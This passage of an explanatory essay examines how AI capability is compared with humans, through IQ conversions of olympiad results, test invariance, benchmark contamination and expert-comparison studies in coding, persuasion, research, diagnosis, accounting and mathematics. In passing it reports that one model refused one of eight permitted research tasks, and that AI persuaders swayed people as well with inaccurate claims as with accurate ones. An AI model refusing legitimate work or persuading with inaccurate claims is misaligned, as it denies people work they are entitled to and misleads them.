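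|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | ~7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 |
| Joining the IMO team | AlphaProof, 2024 (one point below gold) | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 |
| Winning IMO gold | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 (35 points) | ~5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 |
| Full marks at the IMO | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0, 2026 | ~0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the counts it uses are a problem, starting with the six team members. Every country may send six pupils, regardless of how many good ones it has. In India, where about 23 million children are born each year, a team member is 1 in 3.8 million, which converts to an IQ of 175. In Iceland, with about 4,400 births a year, a team member is 1 in 730, which converts to an IQ of 145. The achievement is the same in both countries, but the formula gives IQs 30 points apart.

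The quota also limits how many Americans can win gold. If 30 Americans a year are good enough to win gold but only six may compete, the true rarity of that ability is about 1 in 137,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 165. The table's one-point gap between joining the team and winning gold also reflects American selection, because five of the six team members usually win gold, compared with about one in twelve contestants from all countries. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, gets an IQ of 170 for matching the rung below gold, which is joining the team, although pupils join through American selection exams and not through their olympiad score.

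Canary Institute's formula also counts everyone who never entered a contest as unable to achieve the result. Suppose that for every AIME qualifier, nine other teenagers could have qualified if they had heard of the contest and trained for it. The rarity falls from 1 in 600 to 1 in 59, and the IQ from 144 to 132. The same correction lowers the IQ for a perfect olympiad score only from 177 to 171. This change is small because the scale is so compressed at the top, so it doesn't show that the count is accurate.

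Canary Institute limits its IQ claim to mathematics, says that AI is probably not yet ahead of every human even there, and warns that comparisons with people will soon stop working. It gives the systems' math IQ as "at least 177", since someone with full marks might be able to solve harder problems. The test's ceiling justifies that wording. The same post mentions that AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, which an olympiad score can't reflect. But counting the people who could have got full marks and never competed would lower the estimate, so 177 is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

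The best argument for measuring rarity is that it is based on real people. A norming sample of 2,200 children contains nobody at the level of an olympiad winner, but a national contest draws on a whole country. The olympiad's graders also marked the AI systems' solutions by the same official standard as the contestants'. About one American every two years gets a perfect score, and in July 2026 AI systems did too, which is impressive. Converting that rarity to an IQ of 177 adds only an assumption about the far tail of the normal curve, which no one can check.

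Readers also tend to drop the word "math". Converting a percentile on one test directly into an IQ is an error even for human test-takers, because it ignores regression to the mean. *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, identifies this error on a popular website that converts SAT scores into IQs. The same problem applies to olympiad scores. If olympiad performance correlates with general intelligence at 0.5, the expected IQ of someone whose olympiad score is as rare as an IQ of 177 is 100 + 0.5 × 77, or about 138.

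### When the same score means the same ability

For people, an IQ supports conclusions about abilities that the test didn't touch. Whether it does so for an AI system depends on measurement invariance, the condition that the same score reflects the same ability in two different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a standard definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the latent ability, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. Once an examiner knows a test-taker's ability, learning that the test-taker is a machine should not change which answers the examiner expects. In the Rasch model, this requires every question to be as difficult for machines as for people.

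Having test problems in its training data can inflate an AI's IQ score. An AI of average ability (θ = 0) should get 32 right on the 60-problem test from earlier sections. Suppose copies of half the problems were in its training data, and this made them three logits easier for it. It would then get 96% of those problems right and 54% of the rest, or 45 in all. An examiner who applies the human difficulties to 45 correct answers will estimate an ability of 0.95, or an IQ of 114.

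Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests specifically for AI. They compare giving a language model an IQ test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that test developers calibrated the questions on people, so the calibration may not transfer to AI, and that the trait the test measures, as psychologists define it, may not exist in a machine.

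Sühr and colleagues take their worked example from personality testing. People rate how well "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" describes them. In a sample of 470 people, the answer had a loading (here, a correlation) of 0.60 on the trait of open-mindedness, so the trait explained 0.60² = 36% of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variation and the question barely measured it.

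This example is weaker evidence than it looks because a hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people, so much of the variation could be noise. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 questions, and Sühr and colleagues had to exclude those questions. In their earlier work, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), they also created variation by telling models to play different characters, and again failed to find invariance. But a personality questionnaire has no right answers, so evidence on invariance in ability tests has to come from elsewhere.

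### Questions the system has seen

IQ tests are meant for people who haven't seen the puzzles before. The Mensa Norway puzzles are public, so they, or discussions of their answers, may be in a model's training data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers can also prepare a system for a type of puzzle by working out the abstract form of the problems themselves and writing the solution into a program, as a researcher did for geometric analogies in the 1960s.

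Lott checks for this with a second set of puzzles that has never been online. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test but 116 on the offline one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. On the normal curve, 1 person in 120 scores at least 136, and 1 in 7 scores at least 116. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 136 offline by July 2026. It scored 145 on the public test in September.

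The gaps of 20 and 9 points may reflect harder offline puzzles as well as the effect of exposure. The rise from 116 to 136 on the offline test is more informative, because memorised answers can't easily explain it. The models must have become much better at this kind of puzzle, perhaps partly through practice on similar ones. That is good evidence of skill, but not of how the models would rank among people who have had no such practice.

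### Hard for people, easy for machines

To test invariance, psychometricians estimate each question's difficulty separately in two groups, line up the two scales using a set of anchor questions, and flag any question whose difficulty still differs by more than chance would explain. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) did this for language models that answered the same questions in different languages. On average across ten languages, 48% of the questions in a set of school mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. On MMLU, the figure was 32%. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

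If translation alone changes that many questions for language models, switching from people to language models could easily change more. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared people and models directly in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using more than 4,000 questions from medical licensing exams, English reading tests and the SAT, with difficulties measured on real students. They asked more than 20 models to predict how hard each question would be for students, and the predictions correlated only 0.13 to 0.41 with the real difficulties, depending on the exam. They also had the models answer the questions, and difficulties estimated from the models' mistakes matched the human difficulties even less well.

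The comparison based on mistakes matters more for invariance but is noisier. Twenty test-takers are very few for estimating a question's difficulty, and a question that nearly all of them get right provides hardly any information.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, solved that problem by using the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. They compared difficulty for the models with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, number of reasoning steps and answer length. Most of these measures had little or no correlation with difficulty for the models. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems. However, they had no human test results, and the measures they used are only rough guides to what people find hard.

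The order of difficulty of test questions can differ between people and AI systems. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) describes a sentence about a girl unwrapping something. People easily infer that she will find out what is inside, but this was one of the hardest items in the set for the neural networks of the time. A film review containing the words "stultifyingly contrived" was hard for people to classify and easier for the networks, perhaps because they had learned to treat such words as negative.

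Defenders of AI IQs can reply that the order of difficulty is partly the same for models as for people. Nearly every model on TrackingAI solves the first ten Mensa puzzles, while only five solve number 35 and two solve number 33, so most models also fail the late puzzles that most people fail. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) found that difficulties estimated from language models correlated with human ones on several types of language question, with a correlation of 0.61 for questions about quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

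Both sides are probably right, but about different comparisons. Within one narrow type of puzzle, the features that make an item harder for people often make it harder for models too. Between types, the order of difficulty can reverse, as with the counting and logic questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. A norm table for a single type of puzzle is therefore less misleading than one that mixes several, but it supports fewer conclusions about anything else.

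### Skills the test leaves out

In people, a high score on picture puzzles predicts good performance at many other things, including most jobs. This is the main reason people care about IQ. The prediction depends on correlations found among people, which may not hold for a system built differently.

An early verbal IQ score for ChatGPT was a poor guide to how chatbots did on other problems. In March 2023, a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test, and it scored 155. It then could not name the father of Sebastian's children, as 网易 recounts. If verbal and non-verbal scores correlate at 0.6 in people, those with a verbal IQ of 155 should average about 133 on picture puzzles. A year later, when Lott first tested chatbots on descriptions of the Mensa puzzles, the best scored only slightly above 100.

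*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases models with better scores behaved worse. Models may well learn to give respectable answers to questions about attitudes without any effect on what they do, so these results don't tell us much about reasoning tests. But the blog post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024) says that scores on ability benchmarks, too, may not predict real-world performance the way they do for humans.

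A test that isn't valid for a new kind of test-taker can also underestimate its ability. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog a human intelligence test. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. Similarly, a model that handles images badly may fail a picture puzzle even if it could follow the logic.

### A common factor among models

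The strongest evidence for something like an AI IQ is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests behave this way, and they summarise the pattern with a single general factor, g. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the share of all variation that the largest component accounts for is

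(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For ten tests that correlate at 0.44, this is about 50%. The usual range in people is 40% to 60%.

Models show a stronger pattern. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five. The average correlation between tests varies with the tests and models chosen. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this research, cites averages of 0.56 and 0.73.

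But the factor may mostly reflect progress over time. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15, because older children have more of both, but the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. Krakauer points out that samples of AI models have the same flaw, because later models are better than early ones at everything. Sühr and colleagues add that benchmarks may correlate only because they all reflect a model's size and the amount of its training data.

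A fairer test would compare models released around the same time. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. The main component's share of the variance was 92% for models from March 2023 to early 2024, but 64% for those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. The later figure is based on only four models, too few to establish that the general factor is breaking up.

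The choice of benchmarks matters too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% as a sign that popular benchmarks repeatedly measure the same thing and omit basic cognitive tasks. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call their factor "achievement", because the tests mostly measure what a model has learned and reveal little about how it handles new problems.

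Gabriel Alfour takes the opposite view in a post called "There is no IQ for AI", arguing that AI has no coherent IQ or general factor. That seems too strong as a statistical claim, since all these studies found a general factor. But the factor describes how models differ from one another. It can justify saying that one model is generally more capable than another, or even that a model is two standard deviations above the average model. It can't justify giving a model a human IQ score of 136 or 151, because that also requires the tests to work the same way for models and people.

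A scale normed on AI systems would avoid that requirement, but it would need a population to sample from. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of them adapted from the same few originals, and nobody has agreed on what a representative sample would be. The norms would also go out of date quickly. The best models have gained about two points a month on AI IQ's scale. If typical models improved as fast, a model that was average when it came out would be a standard deviation below average within eight months.

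## Studies that compare AI with experts

Researchers can compare an AI system with people without giving it an IQ. They set the system and some experts the same tasks, mark both in the same way, and report who did better. This requires no norm table or assumed distribution of scores. The tasks don't have to measure the same ability in machines as in people, because the conclusion is only about how well each side did the work. Researchers can also match conditions such as time and tools. But the result applies only to the tasks, experts and conditions in the study.

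### Three results that sound alike

Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than an expert's program on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026). This does not mean that it did better than 86% of experts, or better than the best expert. An invented example with three experts and ten tasks, marked out of 100, shows how much these results can differ.

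| Tasks | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | AI | Best human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| 4 to 6 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| 7 to 9 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Average | 69 | 69 | 69 | 80 | 87 |

The AI has a higher average than every expert, so it beats 100% of them. When it is compared with one expert on one task at a time, it wins 21 of the 30 comparisons, or 70%. Against the best human answer to each task, it wins one time in ten. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. If the experts worked as a team and gave each task to the right specialist, they would average 87 and beat the AI.

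The coding test compared the AI with one expert solution per task. To see what an 86% win rate implies about a percentile, suppose that a different, randomly chosen expert wrote each solution. Let the AI be a points better than the average expert overall, let σ be the standard deviation of ability among experts, and let τ be the standard deviation of the AI's lead over a given expert from task to task. If both vary normally,

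share of tasks won = Φ(a / √(σ² + τ²))

share of experts beaten overall = Φ(a / σ)

| Variation between tasks | Tasks won | Experts beaten overall |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 86% |
| equal to the variation between experts | 86% | 94% |
| twice the variation between experts | 86% | 99% |

Under these assumptions the win rate understates the percentile, because even a much weaker expert sometimes beats the AI on a particular task. But if a single expert had written all 100 solutions, the AI would have beaten only one person, and its percentile among experts could be almost anything.

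In the coding test, each system had up to 12 hours to improve a working program, which was then scored on hidden test cases. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 tasks, 72 of them by more than five points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won on 81, and with one run per task, the difference between the two systems could easily be chance. The result is good evidence that Opus 5.5 beats the typical expert solution on this kind of task. It is weaker evidence about what experts can do when they try to win, since someone who writes a program for their own research may stop improving it once it works well enough.

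### Giving people a fair chance

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made an unusual effort to find strong human opponents for AI in their study of persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. They measured each persuader's effect relative to a neutral chat about another topic.

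| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 | none | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | a week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 4.6 |
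| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues for everyone. Every group except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also earned about £8.50 per conversation, depending on how they did compared with the AI, so weak incentives are unlikely to explain the result.

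The AI moved opinions by about 14 points, while the highest estimate for any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was 9.9. If a system outscores 56 debaters, the counting formula for samples gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of such debaters at its level. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a new persuader would have a below 0.1% chance of beating the AI, but they fit a normal curve to the differences between persuaders, so the figure depends on the curve's tail. Each debater also had only about 18 conversations before coaching, so the individual estimates are noisy.

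The design supports two of the four senses of "superhuman" very well, "better than the average person" and "better than the typical expert". It also gives decent evidence for "better than the best individual", at least among debaters arguing by text. The researchers did not recruit experienced politicians, salespeople or negotiators, and they did not test teams. A debater with two colleagues looking up facts might do considerably better than a debater alone.

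The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test where the AI's lead came from, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Whether the AI is superhuman at persuasion therefore depends on whether its speed should count. A campaign choosing who should answer its text messages has no reason to slow the AI down, so the unrestricted result is the relevant one. The restricted test, which showed no difference, is more informative about whether the AI is better at choosing what to say. It is probably also the better guide to spoken debate, where nobody can deliver 294 words in a second.

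In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for. The AI raised 21.3p more per person than a neutral chat did, and the canvassers raised 6.6p more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. Canvassers also do much of their work face to face, so a text chat may have kept them from using some of their skills. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

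These experiments needed no expert judge because they measured what the person being persuaded believed or gave. But they counted persuasion as success whether or not the arguments were sound. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

### How many experts, and how good

Few studies have the resources to recruit 56 elite opponents. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for *TasteVal*, about three for each of its eight AI research tasks. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The test measures how well someone chooses experiments and interprets the results. To keep programming skill from affecting the results, the experts and AI models only described their experiments, and a separate AI system carried them out. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor (GPU) and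 120 hours overall.

The main result is a "compute multiplier", the GPU time that the best expert on a task needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as much GPU time. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its lead in final quality was much smaller, with an improvement over a simple starting solution that was only 14% larger than the best expert's.

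As in the invented example, an average can hide many losses, so the 2.3 alone doesn't show that Opus 5.5 won on most tasks. It is a geometric mean over seven tasks, because Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight. The multipliers often differed between tasks by orders of magnitude, and a multiplier of 0.5 on four tasks and 17.6 on the other three would also give 2.3.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model's average over six runs with the best of three experts' attempts, which favored the experts. But the best of three people is, on average, only at the 75th percentile of the group the researchers recruited from. The study supports the claim that Opus 5.5 is more efficient than the typical expert at this kind of research, but it can't show that the model is better than the best individual or a research team. The next two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had multipliers of 1.7 and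 1.6, and neither was clearly ahead of the experts.

When a study has only one human reference, it is hard to tell how well even a typical expert would do. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents tried to improve an existing language model, and their results were compared with those of one training recipe built by experts. The model that Opus 5.5 trained did better than the experts' version on 18 test tasks and worse on 18. *Singularity-Bench* concludes that the best agents match the expert recipe, which is a fair description of the scores, but the comparison could easily have missed a modest lead. Opus 5.5 would have needed to win at least 25 of these 36 tasks for the usual statistical test to detect one. Even a clear win would have been over only one recipe, and a second recipe from an equally good team of experts would have an even chance of being better than the first.

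Expert studies could report how many people's pooled answers a system equals, a simple method used in a study of food tasting. *TasteBench* (2026) compares a model with 627 untrained tasters at predicting which of two products the rest of a panel would rate higher. The model was right 66.1% of the time, barely better than the median taster's 65.0%. On a wider set of product pairs, it did about as well as the averaged ratings of two tasters. This method addresses the fourth sense of "superhuman", people working together, which most expert studies leave out.

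### Equal time, unequal tools

Microsoft's 2025 study of medical diagnosis shows how much the choice of tools can matter. It used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI system started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, built on OpenAI's o3, got up to 85.5% of the cases right. Twenty-one American and British physicians averaged about 20%.

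The physicians were generalists working without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. In practice, a generalist who met one of these cases would almost certainly look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The study is good evidence that the system beat generalists working from memory on rare and puzzling cases. It didn't compare the system with the best diagnosticians or with the kind of hospital team that handles such cases.

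Patients would care more about a comparison in which the AI and the experts both use everything they normally have than about one that bans search. Researchers could argue that the ban is fair because a language model has, in effect, already read the textbooks, and it would be a reasonable way to compare what each side knows.

Spending is also hard to equalise. In TasteVal, both sides had the same GPU budget, but an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result. Matching total spending would therefore favour the AI in TasteVal, though it would have favoured people on ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024, when OpenAI's o3 was about 600 times as expensive as a person. A study usually can't equalise hours, computing time and dollars all at once, so it helps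 when researchers report which ones they left unequal.

### Tasks that suit the machine

In October 2026 Mercor, a company that sells benchmarks and expert-made data to AI developers, reported that AI outperforms junior accountants. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, to do four month-end tasks. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and produce a table. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes.

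Mercor had simplified the tasks from *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark it built with the finance company Ramp. The original tasks were meant to stump AI models, so they contained many requirements that are easy to overlook, and one mistake could ruin the rest of the table. This kind of scoring turns small differences in reliability into large differences in score. Someone who gets each of 20 linked steps right 95% of the time will get all 20 right 36% of the time, compared with 98% for someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

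An accountant would normally check an odd number with a colleague, but the participants had no colleagues to ask and no earlier knowledge of the company. Barton acknowledges that the tasks tested what AI is best at, such as following detailed instructions, and left out client communication. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, so the low human average did not surprise them.

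The study supports the claim that Opus 5 is better than the typical junior accountant on this sort of task, and Opus 5 also beat the best of the 12. The study doesn't show how the model compares with senior accountants or with an accounting department. Mercor's commercial interest doesn't clearly favour either side, because the company gains attention from a striking result and also gains when customers conclude that they need harder benchmarks.

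Simplifying tasks so that a computer can score them may also favour AI. TasteVal gives a fast, accurate score after each experiment, whereas real researchers often have to work out for themselves whether an idea is working. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also never tried the tasks without the score, so they might have slowed down just as much.

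### One professional per job

Two other benchmarks use work that professionals do in their jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with the human's without knowing which is which. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied slightly under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI, which created GDPval, reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71%.

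GDPval's open set has 220 tasks, or five per occupation. It can support a claim about professionals across many occupations, but not about those in any single occupation. Winning four of five comparisons is compatible with a true win rate from 28% to over 99%. *APEX-Accounting* points out that none of the five tasks for accountants and auditors covers everyday bookkeeping or month-end work.

The graders are about as skilled as the human contestants, which becomes a problem as models improve. Suppose that a grader picks the better piece of work with probability q, and the AI's work really is better on a share w of the tasks. Leaving out ties, the AI's recorded win rate is

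q × w + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

If graders are right 80% of the time, an AI that is better on every task will win only 80% of the comparisons. Mistakes in an answer key limit scores in the same way. Graders may also make mistakes that favour the AI, for example if they prefer a well-presented report and don't notice an error in it. Using more graders per task would reduce random mistakes, but not the effect of a shared preference.

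*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects. An agent succeeds on a project if its work is at least as good as what the freelancer delivered. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

100% is the wrong benchmark for the AI's 41.3%, because a second freelancer wouldn't score 100% either. If two equally good freelancers did the same projects, and judges called a share t of them ties, each would succeed (1 + t) / 2 of the time. That is 50% with no ties and 80% if three projects in five are ties. Without a second set of freelancers, nobody knows what score the AI needs to be as good as a typical freelancer. Unlike people taking a test, the freelancers were working for a client who would pay the agreed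 price once the work was acceptable, so the best of them could probably have done better.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% doesn't depend on any of this, since the human work stayed the same. It shows that AI agents now often produce work that meets a professional standard, which they almost never did a year earlier. Even a score of 90% would support only the second sense of "superhuman", better than the typical expert, because the AI's work on each project is compared with only one freelancer's.

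### A contest with no human contestants

In the June 2026 Gulf News article *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, Husain (2026) concluded that no model had matched a top human mathematician. The test, First Proof, was a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published, and no mathematician sat it.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Two or three expert referees marked each solution without knowing which system had produced it. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. Seven of the problems had at least one passing solution. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which was about maps between four-dimensional rectangles.

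The human success rate was 100% because a problem was included only if it had a human solution. Leading models had already failed on all ten problems in 30-minute trials. Each human solution came from specialists working in their own field for as long as they needed, from a few hours to four or five months. A top mathematician given 24 hours to solve ten problems from ten different fields might well have solved fewer than seven.

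The last of the four senses, people working together, is the closest match, because the systems were compared with ten groups of specialists. The systems fell short of that standard, but the result doesn't show that they were worse than the best individual. The AI side also had an advantage, because the seven passes pool the results of four systems, at least one of which solved fewer than seven problems. A full run cost between $117 and about $4,800. All the systems used models that were public in May 2026, so the result is a poor guide to newer ones.

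Ten problems are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of research problems, a score of seven out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced an earlier set of ten problems in February, says that ten questions are too few to count as a benchmark.

The pass rate also depends on the grading rules. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to give any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. One solution to Problem 2 followed a published paper almost line by line in places, down to the labels in the argument, without citing it. The paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. The referees passed the solution, although a journal would probably have rejected a human author for the same thing. The seven passes therefore measure whether AI can produce a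 correct proof, which is only part of a mathematician's job.

Difficulty for people was again a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Problem 5, about an equation for random processes, had taken a team of three specialists four to five weeks. One system solved it by a new method that impressed the referees. No system solved Problem 4, which had taken its author about two weeks, working on it a third of the time.

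Mathematics has an advantage over accounting reports and freelance projects because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The referees for Problem 5 could confirm that the new argument was correct whether or not they could have thought of it themselves. Examiners can therefore mark proofs by contestants who are better than they are, provided they can follow each step.

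## Claims about what the system can do

Researchers can find out what an AI system can do without testing any people. In a criterion-referenced claim, they specify a domain of tasks, a standard of success and the conditions, and then report whether the system met the standard. For example, they might report that, given a 30-page lease and ten minutes, without internet access, the system finds every clause that allows a rent increase, in at least 95 of 100 leases drawn at random from a city's records. Anyone with the leases and a reliable answer key can check this.

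The claim is much weaker if any part is missing. A developer who can choose the leases may pick short ones, and one who can run the system a hundred times per lease may report only the best run. The figure of 95 is harder to justify than the other parts, because someone has to decide how well the system must perform.

### Setting a pass mark with the Angoff method

Examiners often make that decision by picturing people, as in the Angoff method from the first section. Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, works through an example with 13 judges and ten questions:

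1. For each question, each judge estimates how many of 100 barely competent candidates would get it right.
2. The examiners average the judges' estimates. The averages run from 88.5% for the easiest question to 66.9% for the hardest.
3. They add up the ten averages, which gives 7.4. A barely competent candidate should get about 7.4 questions right, so the pass mark is 8 out of 10.

The judges evidently had different candidates in mind, because their individual pass marks ran from 57% to 82% in the first round of estimates and from 63% to 79% in the second. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread, from 59% to 81%, among ten lecturers rating a single exam at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. The students averaged 74.6%, with a standard deviation of 15. If their scores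 were normally distributed, about 85% of them would pass at the lowest of the lecturers' marks, but only a third at the highest.

A 1993 National Academy of Education report suggested that judges may be unable to form a stable picture of a borderline candidate. It recommended that the American national school assessment stop using the method.

Lecturers have taught borderline students and can compare their estimates with real results. In Kassab and colleagues' study, the estimates correlated at 0.44 with the share of students who got each question right. Ricker points out in a review of the method that judges can use it to set a mark for any group within a population. They could therefore try to set one for the world's best specialists, but not for anyone better. Judges have no experience of a barely superhuman mathematician, so they can only guess which problems one would solve, and no exam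 results exist to check their guesses.

Using AI models as judges wouldn't stop the pass mark from being based on human performance. Kassab and colleagues tried five models, but gave them the students' grades and told them to picture a borderline student, so the models were also estimating how people would do. Their average pass mark was 68.9%, almost the same as the lecturers' 69.1%.

A standard above human level has to be based on what the work requires. Jaeger proposed a method in 1982, also described by Cizek, in which judges decide whether every candidate should be able to answer a question, rather than estimating how many borderline candidates would. Suppose an airline expects 10,000 cracked parts over the life of its fleet and accepts a 1% chance of missing any of them. Its inspection system may miss at most one crack in a million, even if no human inspector has ever been that reliable.

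### METR's time horizon

The best-known criterion-referenced measure of AI progress has no pass mark. It reports how long a task an AI system can complete half the time, with the length measured in skilled-human working time. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced this "time horizon" in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it as follows:

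1. Collect tasks that a computer can score. They used 170, mostly in software, from picking out a shell script in a list of file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours).
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Successes in one, two and four hours give a human time of two hours.
3. Run each AI system about eight times on every task and record how often it succeeds.
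4. Fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

This is nearly the Rasch model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR gets the difficulties from how long people take, not from right and wrong answers.

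Kwa and colleagues found that systems' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to β = 0.86. With that slope, a system with a two-hour horizon has these chances:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

Time horizons are averages over many tasks of the same length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is evidently only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI.

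GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the curve for those models has the slope in the table, their 80% horizon is about five and a half hours.

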